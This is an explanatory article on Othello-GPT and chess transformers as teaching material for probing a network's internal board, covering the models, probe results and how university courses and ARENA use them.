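# Othello and chess transformers as teaching material for probing a model's internal board

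## Othello-GPT and the board it never sees

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that predicts the next move in the board game Othello. It learns only from lists of moves, without ever receiving a picture of the board, the rules or the colour of any disc, but nearly every move it predicts is legal. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) built it for *Emergent World Representations* to find out whether such a network learns only correlations between moves or forms an internal representation of the board, which researchers in this field call a world model. The question comes from the study of language models, which also learn by predicting the next item in a sequence. Nobody can write down the exact state of the world behind an ordinary text, but a short program can work out the exact state of an Othello board from the list of moves.

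### The rules, and six moves of a game

Two players, Black and White, share an eight-by-eight board and a supply of discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Columns are usually lettered a to h from left to right, and rows numbered 1 to 8 from top to bottom. The game starts with four discs in the centre, black on d5 and e4 and white on d4 and e5.

Black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that one or more opposing discs form an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between it and another disc of the player's own colour. The player then turns over all the opposing discs in every such line. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, these flips are compulsory, and a player who cannot flip any discs forfeits the turn. The game ends when neither side can move, and the player with more discs of their colour showing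 wins.

Rose (2005), in *Othello*, teaches the rules with this opening:

| Move | Player | New disc | Discs that flip | Colour of e5 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | f5 | e5 | black |
| 2 | White | f6 | e5 | white |
| 3 | Black | e6 | e5 | black |
| 4 | White | f4 | e4 and f5 | black |
| 5 | Black | e3 | e4 | black |
| 6 | White | c5 | d5 and e5 | white |

White's f4 flips discs in two directions. It traps f5 against the white disc on f6 and e4 against the white disc on d4. White's c5 flips d5 and e5, which lie in the same row between c5 and the white disc on f5. The disc on e5 changes colour four times in six moves, although neither player plays there.

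### From a game to a list of tokens

A transcript of the same opening is much shorter: f5, f6, e6, f4, e3, c5. It lists the squares played in order but not the discs flipped, so finding the position requires replaying the game by the rules.

Li and colleagues treat each move as a token, the basic unit of a language model's input. Their vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which are filled before play begins. The software replaces each square's name with a number, so A4 becomes 4 and H6 becomes 58. The input doesn't show that C4 is next to B4, and only a move's place in the list indicates whether Black or White played it. In a later study of the same network, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Neel Nanda counts a 61st token for a forfeited turn. In that setup, the network takes the first 59 moves of a game and predicts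 the next move after each one.

The notation can confuse a student who writes a board program from scratch. In the paper by Li and colleagues, the letters mark rows, so A4 is the fourth square of the top row. The paper also gives the possible first moves as C5, D6, E3 and F4, which mirror the C4, D3, E6 and F5 in the federation's rules. Replaying a few of the released games is a good way to check the starting position before computing any labels from it.

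### What the transformer does with the list

Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. It first looks up each token in a table of learned vectors, each 512 numbers long. Each position in the list of moves has its own residual stream, which begins as the vector for that move. The layers then change the stream by adding to it.

A layer adds to the stream in two steps. First come eight attention heads, which gather information from the streams at the current and earlier positions and write it into the current one. A mask blocks all later positions, since otherwise the network could simply copy the answer. After the heads comes a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, write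 the two steps as

$$x^{mid}_t = x^{l}_t + \sum_{h} Att^{h}_l(x^{l}_t), \qquad x^{l+1}_t = x^{mid}_t + MLP_l(x^{mid}_t)$$

Here $x^{l}_t$ is the stream at position $t$ as it enters layer $l$, and the sum runs over the eight heads. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into one score per token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one.

An activation is a vector of numbers that the network computes at one layer and one position in the sequence. The most important activations for the exercises are snapshots of the residual stream. The six-move opening above produces 48 of them, one after each of the eight layers at each move. If the network represents the board after White's c5 anywhere, the place to look is the eight snapshots at the sixth move. Because the stream is a running sum, a researcher can also split any snapshot into the contributions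 of the separate heads and MLPs. Li and colleagues number the layers from 1, while Nanda and colleagues number them from 0, so "layer 6" refers to a different layer in each paper.

During training, the software compares the predicted probabilities at every position with the move that came next and adjusts the weights to make that move more probable. Training does not reward winning. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a later analysis of the network, reports that Othello-GPT has 25 million weights.

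### How often the predicted move is legal

Li and colleagues trained two versions of Othello-GPT. For the championship model, they used human tournament games from two online collections, which have 7,605 and 132,921 games, and kept a fifth of the games for validation. They trained the synthetic model on 20 million computer-generated games whose moves are legal but otherwise random.

In a random game, every legal move is equally likely to come next, so the best possible forecast gives each legal square the same probability and all other squares zero. Nanda found that the synthetic model comes close to this. In the games he examined, the legal moves had nearly identical log probabilities of around −2 (about 14% each), and the illegal moves were near −11 (roughly two in 100,000).

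To measure legality, Li and colleagues went through validation games move by move, took the network's single most probable next move and checked it against the rules. The share of illegal top predictions was:

| Network | Illegal top predictions |
|---|---|
| Synthetic model | 0.01% |
| Championship model | 5.17% |
| Untrained network of the same shape | 93.29% |

The synthetic model therefore errs about once in 10,000 moves. The championship model does much worse, and it is harder to say why. It had less than a hundredth as many games to learn from, and those games were played by people trying to win, so its training rewards predicting what a strong player would do. Because the training sets differ in both size and style of play, comparing the two models cannot separate the effects of these differences. The measure is also lenient, since a network gets full marks for naming one legal move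 even if it ranks the other legal moves badly.

Li and colleagues tested whether the network had memorised its games by removing a branch of the game tree. Black has four possible first moves, and they built a new training set of 20 million games in which none began with C5, which excludes a quarter of all possible games. On sequences absent from its training data, a network trained on this set still made illegal top predictions only 0.02% of the time, which recall of whole games cannot explain.

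Li and colleagues note that different orders of moves can lead to the same position, so some boards in the withheld quarter also arise in the games that remained. They answer that the network only receives moves, so memorisation would not help it with an unfamiliar list of moves, even one that leads to a familiar board. This seems right, but the test does not rule out that the network relies on many short patterns that recur across games, because removing one opening would not remove those patterns.

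### From legal moves to the inside of the network

Legal predictions are evidence about behaviour, and the first study in this line of work used only that kind of evidence. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained a 12-layer transformer on chess transcripts and used the notation to test how well it tracked the board, without adding a classifier. The transcripts record a move as its starting square followed by its ending square, with one token per square, so f1b5 moves a piece from f1 to b5. A researcher can feed the network the beginning of a game and only the starting square of the next move, then see which ending square it predicts.

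Suppose a white bishop stands on f1 and a white pawn on g2. If the network completes the prompt "f1" with g1, it has probably failed to track that the piece is a bishop, because bishops do not move sideways. If it predicts g2, it has probably failed to track the pawn, which blocks the bishop. Toshniwal and colleagues ran 1,000 such prompts on positions between 51 and 100 moves into a game. When the prompt named the piece that really moved next, the top prediction was a legal ending square 97.7% of the time for a model trained on 200,000 games and 74.0% for one trained on 15,000. When the prompt named some other movable piece, the 200,000-game model scored 91.9%. Toshniwal and colleagues attribute the lower score to the training data, which contain sensible moves, while a randomly picked piece may have legal moves but no sensible ones.

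In one variant, the training games sometimes included a letter for the type of piece, which made it possible to ask the network where the knights or bishops were. With the largest training set, the network named the square of a movable piece of the right type 100% of the time when that type moved next in the game, and 99.6% of the time for other types.

These strong results make it hard to believe that the network was not tracking pieces in some way, but they do not show how it did so. A correct answer about the bishop shows that the network had the information it needed, which could have come from one stored board used for every prediction or from a separate trick for each kind of question. Li and colleagues name the chess study as a major motivation and say that it did not examine the form of the representation. Researchers still use chess as a test of this kind. *Chess-World-Model* (2026),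 a benchmark of 10 million games, credits Toshniwal and colleagues with introducing chess for this purpose, though it trains networks to output the complete game state after every move.

Li and colleagues moved to Othello because its rules are simpler than those of chess, while its game tree is still far too large to memorise. They studied the network's activations using probes and interventions. A probe is a separate classifier trained to read some fact, such as the content of square f5, from the activations. An intervention changes an activation during a run to test whether the predicted moves change as they should on the altered board.

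This setting is good material for learning both tools, mainly because a student always has the right answer. A short program turns any list of moves into the exact contents of all 64 squares, so students can check every probe reading and generate new labelled examples with almost no effort. With ordinary text, somebody would have to decide what the true state was and label it by hand.

The network is also small and freely available. Li and colleagues released the weights, games and code. Nanda later posted both trained versions online as *Othello-GPT-Transformer-Lens*, in files of 101 megabytes each. A class can therefore skip the training and start with the probes.

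Roughly speaking, a function of the moves is linear if each move makes a fixed contribution and the answer is the sum of those contributions. Whether a square is occupied is linear in this sense, because a square outside the centre is full exactly when its token has appeared in the move list. The colour of a disc generally can't be computed this way, because the discs a move flips depend on the other moves in the game. In the opening above, White's f4 on move four flips e4 and f5. If the game had instead begun f5, d6, c5, the same move on the same turn would flip e4 and e5 and leave f5 black, since White would have a disc on d6 and none on f6.

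A probe that only separates empty squares from full ones is less useful to a student, because it may be reading little more than a copy of the input. Li and colleagues therefore trained their probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. If a linear probe can read the colours accurately from an activation, the network's own layers must have done most of the computation needed to replay the game.

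## Where these models are taught and what students do with them

Three courses with public materials teach Othello-GPT. ARENA, a free curriculum for people who want to do technical work on AI safety, has coding exercises on it. A Heidelberg University seminar spent a session on it in 2024, and Northeastern University has used it in two classes on probing. All three courses belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies a network's weights and activations to work out how it computes its answers. Most other courses in the field teach probing on language models.

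### An exercise set in ARENA

Callum McDougall created ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) around an in-person bootcamp of four to five weeks, but anyone can work through the material online. Kaieda (2026), in *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, lists the contents as of 12 August 2026. The interpretability chapter, the largest of five, had twelve exercise sets. Set 1.3.1 covered linear probes. Set 1.5.3 covered OthelloGPT, next to sets on a network that checks whether brackets balance and another that does modular arithmetic.

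A student can therefore learn linear probing in ARENA without seeing an Othello board, because the Othello set is a case study and probably optional. Kaieda reports that ARENA's documents are unclear about this, because the README marks everything in the chapter after the first two sets as optional, while the website doesn't separate required sets from optional ones. Othello GPT is among the optional resources in BlueDot Impact's *Transformers and Mechanistic Interpretability*, a unit in another organisation's version of the curriculum.

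Before starting the chapter, a student needs Python, some linear algebra and practice with PyTorch, the standard library for neural networks. Kaieda got stuck more often on the shapes of arrays than on the mathematics. These shapes are easy to confuse when probing Othello-GPT. If a student runs 50 games of 59 moves through the model, the activations at one layer form an array of 50 × 59 × 512 numbers. A linear probe for the whole board is an array of 512 × 64 × 3, with one vector for each possible state of each square. Multiplying the two gives 50 × 59 × 64 × 3 scores. This takes one line of code, but a student who loses track of which axis is which can easily compare the prediction for one move with the board after a different move.

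### How McDougall builds exercises, and whether Othello fits

McDougall starts from code that already runs, preferably a notebook with visible output. For the exercise set on indirect object identification (how a language model works out which of two people in a sentence receives something), the starting point was a demonstration notebook by Neel Nanda. McDougall then replicates the main results, writing explanations along the way and organizing the code into short, heavily annotated functions. Most of this work took one intense weekend for each of three exercise sets.

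The notebook becomes a set of exercises only after this. Each section usually gets three to six learning objectives, and each exercise should test one idea. One set covers superposition, where a network packs more features into its activations than they have dimensions. The original notebook for that set had an important calculation hidden inside a plotting function, so McDougall made it a separate exercise. Anything that delayed the replication is likely to become a hint. Sections should end with a satisfying result, ideally a plot or model output, because just passing a test is less rewarding.

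McDougall also looks for topics that combine theory with coding, don't need excessive computing power and, at least in interpretability, belong to an active area of research. McDougall left out causal tracing, a method for locating where a network stores a fact, partly because few people were still working on it. It also seemed unsatisfying to implement because it involved a lot of careful execution and few new ideas.

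Othello-GPT suits this method well. A working notebook exists, and Nanda estimates that the core results behind it represent about 20 hours of work, so an experienced person could plausibly replicate them in a weekend. The code for a probe is short, and trying it helps students see that the choice of labels can decide whether a linear probe succeeds, which is otherwise easy to miss. The exercise also ends with a result students can see, a board drawn from the activations next to the true one.

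It is less clear whether the topic is still active research. People keep publishing on it. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) cites follow-up work on more detailed probing and on chess, checkers and mazes, and a UCLA thesis, *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, analyzes a transformer trained on a six-by-six board. But the result that makes the best exercise dates from 2023 and isn't seriously in doubt, and researchers are now more interested in how the network computes the board. An exercise set that ended with an accurate linear probe would meet McDougall's other criteria, but it would teach a finished piece of research.

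### Notebooks, weights and hardware

Training Othello-GPT from scratch is the only part that takes a lot of computing power. *othello-gpt-probing*, a modified copy of the code by Li and colleagues, includes the original instructions, which by default use eight graphics processors (GPUs) and up to about 12 gigabytes of memory on each. A student can download the trained network and probes, and so could go straight to the notebooks for editing the board or for mapping which squares influence a predicted move.

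A linear probe with 512 inputs, 192 outputs and a bias for each output has 98,496 parameters, compared with 25 million in Othello-GPT. The amount of data affects computing time more than the probe's size does. In *Probing Emergent World Representations in Transformer Networks*, Chiu, Hazineh and Zhang trained each probe on more than a million games, and every game supplied 59 pairs of an activation and a board. Running the games through Othello-GPT probably takes most of the computing time, so a class can save time by storing the activations and reusing them, or by using fewer games.

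For ARENA as a whole, Kaieda recommends starting in Google Colab, which runs notebooks in a browser and needs no installation. Kaieda also ran material from the interpretability chapter on an Apple Silicon Mac without trouble. ARENA's setup page explains how to rent a GPU. Students with access to a university cluster can also follow the instructions in *othello-gpt-probing*, which allow about 15 minutes to install the software and download the data, and 10 minutes to convert it. Each probe then trains as a separate job.

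Those instructions have the same mismatch in layer numbering. The original command for training a probe and the newer one both use layer 6 as their example, but the newer one counts layers from zero, following TransformerLens, a library for inspecting transformers, so it selects the seventh layer.

Anyone who wants to train a network can choose a small one. Chiu and colleagues trained versions with between one and eight layers and either one or eight attention heads. The smallest, with one layer and one head, predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and the larger ones exceeded 99%. In a later paper on the same project, the team found that a network with four layers and one head responded to edits to its internal board much as the full-sized one did. A linear probe could read board information from the one-layer network, but that network didn't respond to edits in the same way, so it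 is a poor choice for a class that wants to go beyond probing.

Another option is to shrink the board. alfredclwong (2025), who replicated the work as a self-study project, trained a network with 6 million weights on six-by-six Othello, and it predicted legal moves 99.97% of the time. Mixing this kind of code with the original needs care because the two number the squares differently. Li and colleagues use letters for rows, which makes D3 token 27. In alfredclwong's description of the full-sized game, A1 is token 0 and B1 is token 1, so D3 would be token 19 and refer to a different square. Every token would still be a valid input, so the program would run but make bad predictions.

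### The Heidelberg session, in order

Frederick Riemenschneider taught *Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), an English-language seminar for bachelor's and master's students at Heidelberg University. In the preliminary schedule, Riemenschneider (2024) asked students to read up to two papers for each Thursday session and to email questions or comments by Tuesday afternoon. These emails and a presentation counted toward the grade. An implementation project followed the semester.

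In a session on 7 November 2024, Tapken (2024, *Othello-GPT*) presented the Othello work of Li and colleagues and of Nanda and colleagues, after admitting to a bias toward the view that language models "simply use heuristics". The session began with the model's behaviour, covering the share of illegal predictions and the test for memorisation.

Tapken then probed the network's activations. With colour labels, nonlinear probes could read the board but linear probes did badly, so Tapken's interim conclusion was that any internal board "does not have a simple linear form". Tapken then warned that correlation is not causation. A probe can find information in an activation that the network never uses, so the next step was an intervention.

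The first edits used gradient descent, the method that normally trains a network's weights. Here the weights of the probe stay fixed and the activation changes instead:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{CE}(p_\theta(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

In this formula, $x$ is the activation, $p_\theta$ is the probe and $B'$ is the board the editor wants the probe to output. The loss $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ measures how far the probe's output is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. The editor repeats the step until exactly one disc changes colour, for example from black to white. If the network's new predictions are legal on the altered board, the edit counts as evidence that the network uses its internal board.

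Tapken revealed "one flaw" only at this point. Black and White take turns, so the colour of the player to move depends on how many moves have been played. The linear probes work once the squares are labelled relative to the player to move. Edits also become simpler, because adding a suitable multiple of a probe's vector to the activation can replace the gradient descent. The rest of the session covered how the network might track empty squares and flipped discs, and returned to the warning about causation.

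This order follows the history of the research, so students spend much of the session with a wrong conclusion. That seems a good use of their time. Starting with player-relative labels would be quicker, but the linear probe would work at once, and students would have no reason to suspect that a probe trained on other labels could miss the same information.

Tapken remained somewhat sceptical at the end and asked for statistical tests. Another complaint was that error rates alone are a weak measure. One suggested alternative was Jaccard similarity, the number of moves that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, if a network favours four moves and three of them are among the five legal moves, the similarity is 3/6, or 0.5. A check of only the top prediction could score the same network as fully correct. Tapken also wondered whether the network represents the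 four centre squares differently, which is a reasonable question because no move is ever played there.

One of the seven selected discussion questions in the slides is how to make sure that a probe's dataset reflects the feature of interest, and what to do when some categories are much more common than others. Othello has this problem. After six moves the board holds ten discs, so a probe that always answers "empty" gets 54 of 64 squares right, or 84%, without reading anything from the network.

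Another question is about the championship model, where edits to the board had a surprisingly strong effect on the scores of some illegal moves. The student suspected that the model might merely be imitating the edge and corner moves that good players like. This worry is plausible and is a reason to give beginners the synthetic model first.

The other, more general questions included how to choose which neurons to switch off in an experiment, what other kinds of probe might add, and why an edit counts as evidence of a causal role. Students also asked how the results would carry over to real-world tasks and whether there was an example of such an experiment outside games. Othello is convenient because the true board state is known, but that doesn't help answer the last two questions.

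At the closing session in February 2025, Riemenschneider's *Looking Back* (2025) summarized the Othello session in three points: the network represents the board internally, probes can be linear or nonlinear, and black/white labels differ from mine/yours labels. It left out the edits, which took up a large part of Tapken's talk. For the final project, students could independently reimplement one of the seminar's approaches or explore their own idea, in a report of at most eight pages. They could choose Othello, though none of Riemenschneider's suggested projects mentioned it.

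### A cautionary tale at Northeastern

Two students at Northeastern University, Chowdhury and Bompilwar, prepared a class on probing for 19 September 2024. Their notes, *Probing* (2024), pair Othello-GPT with amnesic probing, a method that removes a property from a network's activations and checks whether its predictions get worse. The two fit together well because editing Othello-GPT's activations replaces a fact about the board, while amnesic probing tries to erase one.

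The notes are less reliable on Othello itself. Chowdhury and Bompilwar report that nonlinear probes beat linear ones and link to Nanda's notebook, but they leave out the change of labels that had overturned this result more than a year earlier. They also give the size of the synthetic dataset as 2.4 million games, but Li and colleagues trained on 20 million. A student who relied on these notes would reach the same conclusion that the Heidelberg session presented in order to refute it.

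David Bau, one of Li's co-authors, taught probing in the university's later course, a spring course on the inner workings of neural networks (Northeastern University, 2026). The slides, Neural Mechanics' *Probing* (2026), present the original Othello results first, followed by the question "What is wrong with this?" Students wanted to know how complex a probe should be and whether simple ones are enough.

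In a recorded class on 19 February (Bau Lab, 2026), Bau continued the discussion and called the episode a "personal lesson of how to do probing wrong". One moral he drew was to look at the data before settling on a question. A noisy result may be clean on some systematic part of the data, and here a linear probe worked once Nanda looked at every other turn. Bau was embarrassed that the original team hadn't tried this.

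The other lesson was that a powerful probe can mislead. Bau compared nonlinear probes to calculators in a mathematics test. If every student has one, a perfect score no longer shows what the students know. The class then covered control tasks, in which a researcher trains the same kind of probe on meaningless labels to see how much the probe can learn by itself.

Othello was only an example here. For their projects, teams studied how large language models encode concepts from fields outside computer science, aiming to write publishable papers.

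### Courses that use other networks

Several universities teach similar tools without Othello. The closest example is a project at the University of Amsterdam, which Carcassi planned around one small network for all groups (*Mechanistic interpretability for uncovering world models*, 2025). Teaching at Stanford, at Saarland University (*Implementing Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, 2025) and in a seminar at the University of Utah concentrates on language.

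| Course | What students study | Basis for assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Carcassi, Amsterdam, 2025/26 | A small model of a well-defined world, such as a maze | Two presentations and a write-up of about three pages |
| Stanford, CS 221M, spring 2026 | Mainly large language models | Participation and a reimplemented experiment |
| Saarland University, winter 2025/26 | Interpretability methods for language processing, including probing | Final project with a report and code |
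| University of Utah, CS 7930 | Mechanistic interpretability, with knowledge of language models required | Participation |

Carcassi hadn't chosen a network when announcing the Amsterdam course, but wanted one small enough for everyone to work with and trained on a world simple enough that students would know in advance what they might find in the weights. Othello-GPT meets both conditions. The groups were to apply different existing tools to the same network and compare their findings at a fair in the last week. The only technical requirement was some knowledge of Python, so the course is a much gentler introduction than ARENA.

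The Stanford lecture *Probes* uses sentences such as "the Eiffel Tower is in" and greetings in English and Spanish. It also uses a story about a professor who wants more students to pass the final exam to show that a direction which separates two groups well need not be the right direction for an edit. Students who pass tend to have higher grades and hand in more assignments, and grades and assignments are correlated. A classifier fitted to this data might separate those who pass from those who fail by giving grades a positive weight and assignments a negative one, but it would be wrong to conclude that students should hand in less work.

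So a course can teach the central warning about probes using language models, which are the systems most students want to understand. Othello's advantage is that students can also check the results of editing the model's internal board, since a program can list exactly which moves should be legal on the altered board.

Students in the Stanford course could still study Othello in the final project, which counts for 75% of the grade according to the *CS 221M Mechanistic Interpretability Syllabus*. Under the *CS 221M Final Project Description*, students reimplement a key experiment from an interpretability paper published in the past five years. The first Othello-GPT paper was recent enough to qualify, although the three example projects the staff recommend cover other topics.

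### From a student project to a paper

The work by Chiu and colleagues shows that such a project can go beyond repeating earlier work. The three Harvard researchers, whose report is filed online under "miniprojects", started with the published code and games and changed the labels as Nanda had done. Their new question was whether a smaller network also forms an internal board and uses it. They also tried to read the attention heads' weights directly, but the matrices looked random, and the team acknowledged that it couldn't explain them.

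The project became a workshop paper, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023). The paper includes the project's probes, edits and comparison of network sizes, but not the random-looking matrices. The project is a sensible template for other class projects. Replicating the known result first lets students check their code, and changing one thing, here the size of the network, can then produce a finding of their own.

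Both versions state that White moves first in Othello, but under the official rules Black does. Swapping the colour names throughout doesn't affect player-relative labels. But if a student combined a board program from one project with a trained black/white probe from another, the probe's answers could be reversed.

### What students learn from it

No published study appears to measure what students learn from Othello exercises, or whether they learn probing better on a board game than on a language model. Northeastern University invited students in its 2026 course to join a study of learning outcomes, but no results seem to have appeared, and Othello was a small part of that course.

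The remaining evidence is anecdotal. According to the Saarland course page, motivated students can learn a lot, and some past projects led to publications. Kaieda notes that ARENA alumni have gone on to organizations such as Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. But people who sign up for a month-long bootcamp may well have been heading for such jobs already, and their careers don't distinguish the effect of one optional exercise set from that of the other material.

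Stanford grades projects on whether students replicated a key figure and whether a classmate could follow the explanation. For Othello, a student could produce the right figure by running Nanda's notebook from top to bottom, so grades don't settle the question either. A better test would be to give students an unfamiliar network and a plausible but badly chosen set of labels, and count how many work out why the linear probe fails.

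## Training linear and nonlinear probes to read the board

To probe Othello-GPT, a student runs games through the network, saves its activations and fits a probe to them. The network stays frozen, meaning its weights don't change. Neural Mechanics reduces classic probing to three steps: define a concept with labelled examples, train a probe on half of them, and measure its accuracy on the other half. Othello needs extra care because each activation must be matched to the right board and the examples are grouped by game.

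### From a saved game to a score

A full game gives 59 activations at each of the eight layers. For 1,000 games, the activations from one layer take up about 120 megabytes at four bytes per number, and those from all eight take up nearly a gigabyte. For 100,000 games, a single layer's activations take up 12 gigabytes, so it is easier to compute them in batches and discard them after use.

A board program then replays each game and records the contents of all 64 squares after every move. The activation at the sixth move goes with the board after that move, including any flipped discs. If the program assigns colours by counting moves, with Black on the odd ones, a pass will give later discs the wrong colour. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, ran the released network on 1,000 random games whose move lists did not mark passes. The network predicted a legal move 99.94% of the time overall, but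 98.67% of the time right after a pass.

The next step is to set some of the data aside for testing. Li and colleagues paired each activation with its label and split the pairs at random, 80% for training and 20% for validation. The student then fits one classifier per square. For an activation $x$ of 512 numbers, the linear probe is

$$p(x) = \operatorname{softmax}(Wx)$$

where $W$ has three rows, one each for black, white and empty. Each row is a direction in the space of activations. Multiplying it by $x$ gives a score for that state, and the softmax turns the three scores into probabilities. The nonlinear probe puts a hidden layer of $H$ units in between:

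$$p(x) = \operatorname{softmax}(W_1 \operatorname{ReLU}(W_2 x))$$

Here $W_2$ computes $H$ intermediate scores, the ReLU function replaces the negative ones with zero, and $W_1$ combines the results into three final scores. The zeroing lets the probe respond to combinations of features. For example, it can learn to answer "black" when exactly one of two features is present and "white" otherwise, which no linear probe can do.

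| Probe | Weights for one square | Weights for 64 squares |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3 × 512 = 1,536 | 98,304 |
| Nonlinear, 64 hidden units | 64 × 512 + 3 × 64 = 32,960 | 2,109,440 |
| Nonlinear, 512 hidden units | 512 × 512 + 3 × 512 = 263,680 | 16,875,520 |

These counts leave out bias terms. The largest set of probes has about two thirds as many weights as Othello-GPT. A student can reduce the 64-unit version to 45,056 weights by sharing one hidden layer among all 64 squares. The released code, *Othello World* (2023), lets users set the layer and the number of hidden units, and its example uses 64 hidden units.

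Training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the probe gives to the true state. Published settings vary a lot. Nanda and colleagues had 3.5 million games available and used a learning rate of 0.01, but their linear probes converged after about 100,000 training samples. *MetaOthello* (2026), a study of transformers trained on several variants of the game, used 100,000 games and a learning rate of 0.00003, with at most ten passes through the data. Both studies stopped training when results on validation data no longer improved. Both used player-relative labels, but the procedure is the same for colour labels.

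The score is the share of squares that the probe gets wrong on the held-out data, taking its most probable state as the answer.

### The results with colour labels

Li and colleagues trained both kinds of probe at every layer of three networks: the synthetic model, the championship model and a randomised network. They report these error rates, in per cent:

| Layer | Randomised, linear | Championship, linear | Synthetic, linear | Randomised, nonlinear | Championship, nonlinear | Synthetic, nonlinear |
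|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

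On the synthetic model, the best linear probe gets about 13 of the 64 squares wrong on an average board, while the best nonlinear probe gets about one wrong. The nonlinear error falls steadily through the first seven layers and then rises at the eighth, perhaps because the last layer prepares the move scores and no longer has to represent the whole board.

Students who repeat the exercise will probably get somewhat different numbers. Nanda and colleagues report about 25% error for the linear colour probe at most layers, and Garg found 25.5%. Garg's nonlinear probe had 10.8% error, much worse than the original, but it was trained on only about 4,700 positions per square, and Garg treats its accuracy as a lower bound. A class working with a few hundred games may therefore find that its nonlinear probe falls well short of 98% accuracy.

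### Why an untrained network beats chance

A linear probe can read about 72% of the squares from a randomised network, which has not been trained on any games. To judge that figure, a student needs to know how well a constant answer would do. The paper by Li and colleagues is confusing on this point. The main text gives 52.95% for a probe that always answers "empty", while a footnote gives that probe an error rate of 47%. After move $t$ of a game without passes, $60 - t$ squares are empty, which averages 30 out of 64 over the first 59 moves. The constant answer is therefore right about 47% of the time and wrong about 53% of the time, which is consistent with Garg's measured accuracy of 46%.

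The rest of the untrained network's advantage probably comes from information about which squares are occupied. Even random weights give each of the 60 moves its own vector, and the attention heads mix vectors from earlier moves into the current position. The mixture is arbitrary, but a linear probe can still learn to extract some information from it about which moves the players have made. A probe that identified exactly which squares were full but guessed the colour of each disc would get half the full squares wrong, for an overall error of 26.6%. All the probes on the randomised network have error rates within 2.5 percentage points of this.

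The same arithmetic makes the linear probe's result on the trained network look even weaker. If all the errors in its 20.4% overall error rate concern colour, the probe gets the colour of about 38% of the discs wrong, compared with 50% for random guessing. On the same assumption, the best nonlinear probe gets about 3% wrong.

Nanda and colleagues report a very different baseline. Their linear probes on a randomised network reached only 34% to 37% accuracy, lower than a probe would score by always answering "empty". They don't explain the gap. A properly fitted probe should at least match that constant answer, so a student who gets a similar result should check the learning rate and the labels before drawing conclusions about the network.

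### Hidden units and the age of a square's state

Li and colleagues also varied the number of hidden units and found that larger probes were more accurate. A larger probe may extract more of what the network has computed, or it may compute more itself. Running the same sweep on the randomised network helps to distinguish these explanations, because any improvement there cannot come from something the network learned.

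In the second part of the sweep, Li and colleagues grouped the validation examples by how long a square had been in its current state. In the six-move opening, White's c5 has just turned e5 white, while d4 has been white since the start. For probes of moderate size, accuracy was highest for squares whose state had lasted for some time but not too long. Li and colleagues infer that the network takes a while to encode a change and later starts to lose that information.

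Lower probe accuracy on squares that have kept their state for many moves is weak evidence that the model forgets them. A square can only have kept its state for 40 moves if the game is at least 40 moves old, so long-lasting states all come from late positions. Nanda and colleagues found that their probes lost accuracy towards the end of the game, which could explain part of the apparent forgetting. A student could check by comparing probe accuracy on old and new states at the same move number.

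### Why the board seemed to have no linear form

Li and colleagues had good reasons for their reading of the tables. Training Othello-GPT lowered the linear probe's error by only five to seven points compared with the randomised network, but lowered the nonlinear probe's error by 14 to 25 points. They repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds, and the standard deviations never exceeded 0.1 points. The board is also generally a nonlinear function of the moves, so the need for a nonlinear probe was unsurprising.

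The researchers tried linear probes before turning to nonlinear ones. In the Bau Lab recording, Bau remembers thinking that a linear classifier ought to work and says that Li tried very hard to get one. The paper first says that if the network has an internal board, that board is not linear in any simple way. By the end, it drops the condition and says that the representation appears to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

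Most students who had only these tables would probably agree. The tables show that the trained network's activations carry far more information about colour than the untrained network's do, and that no fixed set of three directions per square, used at every move, separates black, white and empty well. They don't establish that the network has no linear representation of the board, because the linear probe tested only one way of describing the board.

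Nanda thought the network might store the board nonlinearly, or it might store simpler features linearly, which the probe's hidden layer then combined into colours. Either would produce the same table. He leaned towards the second explanation, though he counted the successful edits by Li and colleagues as moderate evidence for the first.

### When the probe does the work

A strong enough probe can compute the board itself. In Nanda's extreme case, a researcher uses a powerful model as the probe, and it extracts the list of moves from the activations and replays the game. This probe would predict the board perfectly, but its score would not show whether Othello-GPT had worked out the board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still raises this doubt about the original nonlinear probes.

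The usual way to measure the danger is the control task from Bau's class, which comes from language research. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of a language model called ELMo. Their meaningless labels were random tags, one for each word in the vocabulary, which a probe can only memorise. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

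| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units, with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

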